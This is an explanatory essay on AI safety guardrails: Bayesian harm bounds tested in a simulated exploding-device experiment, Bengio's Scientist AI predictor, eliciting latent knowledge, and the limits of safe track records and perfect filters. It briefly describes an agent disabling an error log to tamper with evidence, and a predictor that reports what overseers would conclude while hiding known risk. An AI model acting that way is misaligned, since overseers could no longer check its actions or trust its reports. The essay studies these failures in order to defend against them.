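In the experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determined which features earned a point. Random noise changed the reward at each step. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the device exploded and the episode ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible rules.

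Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that used the true rule nearly eliminated explosions when C, the limit on risk per step, was small enough, but not when C was 0.1. A 10% risk at every step would add up to a 93% risk over 25 steps. To keep the total at 1%, the limit per step would have to be about 0.04%.

The cautious guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to zero, it rejected almost every action, which gave few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior, and sometimes worse, with more explosions and less reward. With 1,024 equally likely rules, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. The agent could therefore do very little at the values of α that give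 a strong guarantee. The test was also favourable, because the true rule was one of those considered.

A cautious guardrail has an advantage over averaging when an agent might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory defines harm as a program breaking, and another defines it as the error log recording the break. They make the same predictions as long as the log works, so observations can't distinguish them. If the agent disables the log, later data will favour the theory about the log. But with a small enough α, both theories are still in the plausible set before the first tampering. If the correct theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can refuse to allow it.

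### From the oracle to the Scientist AI

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing this idea into a design called the Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal safety argument for it. Ordinary code outside the predictor proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their risks.

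The new guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the difference is too large. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, and raising it from one to two in a million adds 0.69. Doubling a small risk therefore adds almost the same amount whatever the starting level. The comparison also accounts for cases where doing nothing is dangerous.

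The 2024 bound applies to risk under the true theory, while the 2026 safety result measures risk under the posterior. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the data contain no trace of the billing job, the predictor can assign a low risk to deletion without violating the guarantee. The earlier bound is more directly relevant to choosing actions on which there is little data, although it is harder to compute.

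*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before anyone deploys the patch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could also be used to train an agent with honesty guarantees. His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late.

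### Whether overseers can trust the predictor

A guardrail can be no more reliable than the probabilities it receives. Suppose the predictor's data include an email, unseen by its overseers, that mentions the billing job. A network that reports the risk implied by all its data would report a high risk. Another network might have learned to report what the overseers would conclude after inspecting the disk, that deletion is safe. The two networks give the same answers wherever the overseers can check, so training on checked answers can't distinguish them. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior may still have this problem, because it may report more confidence than the evidence supports.

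One response is to keep several definitions of harm and refuse an action if any plausible definition counts it as harmful. The set would include both "the files are needed" and "an overseer would believe that the files are needed". But it might also include "an overseer would not understand the action", which would block most of the advanced work people want such a system to do. An ordinary ensemble may also miss the important definition. If that definition has 1% of the posterior weight, five independent draws will all miss it 95% of the time.

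Bengio and colleagues instead try to change what the predictor learns. Their training data would record most text as claims, such as "the user wrote that the files are unused", and the predictor would have to infer separately whether the files are unused. Asking whether the files are unused would then differ from asking what someone would say about them. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects after deployment, so it would not directly favor predictions that hide a risk.

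They argue that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to arise by accident, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 40 underestimates, each with an independent 50% chance, all 40 would occur together about once in a trillion cases. But one learned habit, such as giving a low risk to any action that leaves no visible trace, could produce all 40. The theorem assumes that such patterns are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

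In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. He accepted that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but considered it enough for safety. That seems plausible if the predictor gives no answer and the system then refuses to act, but less so if the predictor fails to use the email and reports a low risk.

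The reply is therefore stronger against deliberate deception than against overconfidence. The 2026 paper defines honesty as approximating the posterior, which allows for errors from limited computation. It also acknowledges that a neural network's direct answers can be unreliable out of distribution, and proposes improving them by averaging over explicit intermediate explanations. The method for separating claims from facts is so far a set of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

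### Why a safe record cannot rule out a rare disaster

An agent might have deleted 1,000 folders without causing a disaster. With a uniform prior on the probability of disaster, the expected chance of one on the next trial after n safe trials is

1 / (n + 2)

With a uniform prior on the chance of disaster, an agent that has completed 1,000 safe trials should put the chance of disaster on the next trial at about one in 1,000. It would need 999,998 safe trials to bring that down to one in a million. After n safe trials, the chance of at least one disaster in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). For example, if an agent has deleted 1,000 files safely, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 deletions will be a disaster.

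The uniform prior may be too pessimistic, but the trials provide little evidence for a much more optimistic one. If the true risk is one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 trials will all be safe. If it is one in 1,000, the chance is 37%. The safe record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by only 2.7. An agent that started with an expected risk of one in a million could keep that estimate after 1,000 safe trials, but almost all the support for it would come from the prior.

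The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike. A thousand safe deletions of temporary files are weak evidence about deleting a customer database.

Knowledge of how a disaster would happen can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a deletion causes permanent loss only if the files were needed and the backup also fails. If each has an independent probability of one in 1,000, the risk of permanent loss is one in a million. Developers can test a backup 1,000 times without risking a disaster. But if the agent also has permission to delete the backup, one mistake could cause both failures, and developers can no longer multiply the two probabilities.

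### Irreversible actions and the cost of caution

An agent can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. It could move the folder to cheaper storage for 30 days instead of deleting it. If a program needed the files, someone would restore them, at a cost of perhaps 2 points instead of 50. With the original probabilities and no further evidence, the expected value would then be

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.16

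compared with −4.64 for deletion. The delay gives a monthly job time to fail visibly, though an annual job could still fail after the files are gone.

When an action has no reversible version, the acceptable risk depends on the stakes. If the user doesn't mind losing unused files, deletion gains 1 point when it goes well and loses 50 when it doesn't, so it is worthwhile at risks below about 2%. If the possible loss were 10,000 points, the limit would be 0.01%. A single threshold for all actions would block many harmless ones or allow some catastrophic ones.

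Asking also takes effort from the user. Suppose each question subtracts 0.1 points for that effort. If she always recognizes a dangerous deletion, asking is worthwhile for risks between 0.2% and 90%. Below that range the agent should delete the files, and above it the agent should leave them alone. But if she receives so many requests that she approves most without reading them, she might catch only one dangerous deletion in ten, and then asking isn't worthwhile at any level of risk. The same is true if she reads every request but rarely knows which programs use the files. An agent should therefore ask only about matters the user can judge, and use read-only checks for the rest.

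Refusal can also cause harm. In the experiment with the exploding device, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action. But a real agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so before starting, the agent needs to check that it can finish or reverse the job.

Some rules cannot be fully enforced without unnecessary refusals. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a computable filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. No such algorithm exists for a rule against writing programs that would ever delete a certain file, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will eventually do. A filter that blocks all the forbidden programs must therefore also block infinitely many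 harmless ones. The proof gives no error rate for real use, and developers can avoid this difficulty by restricting the agent to a small set of commands whose effects are easy to check.
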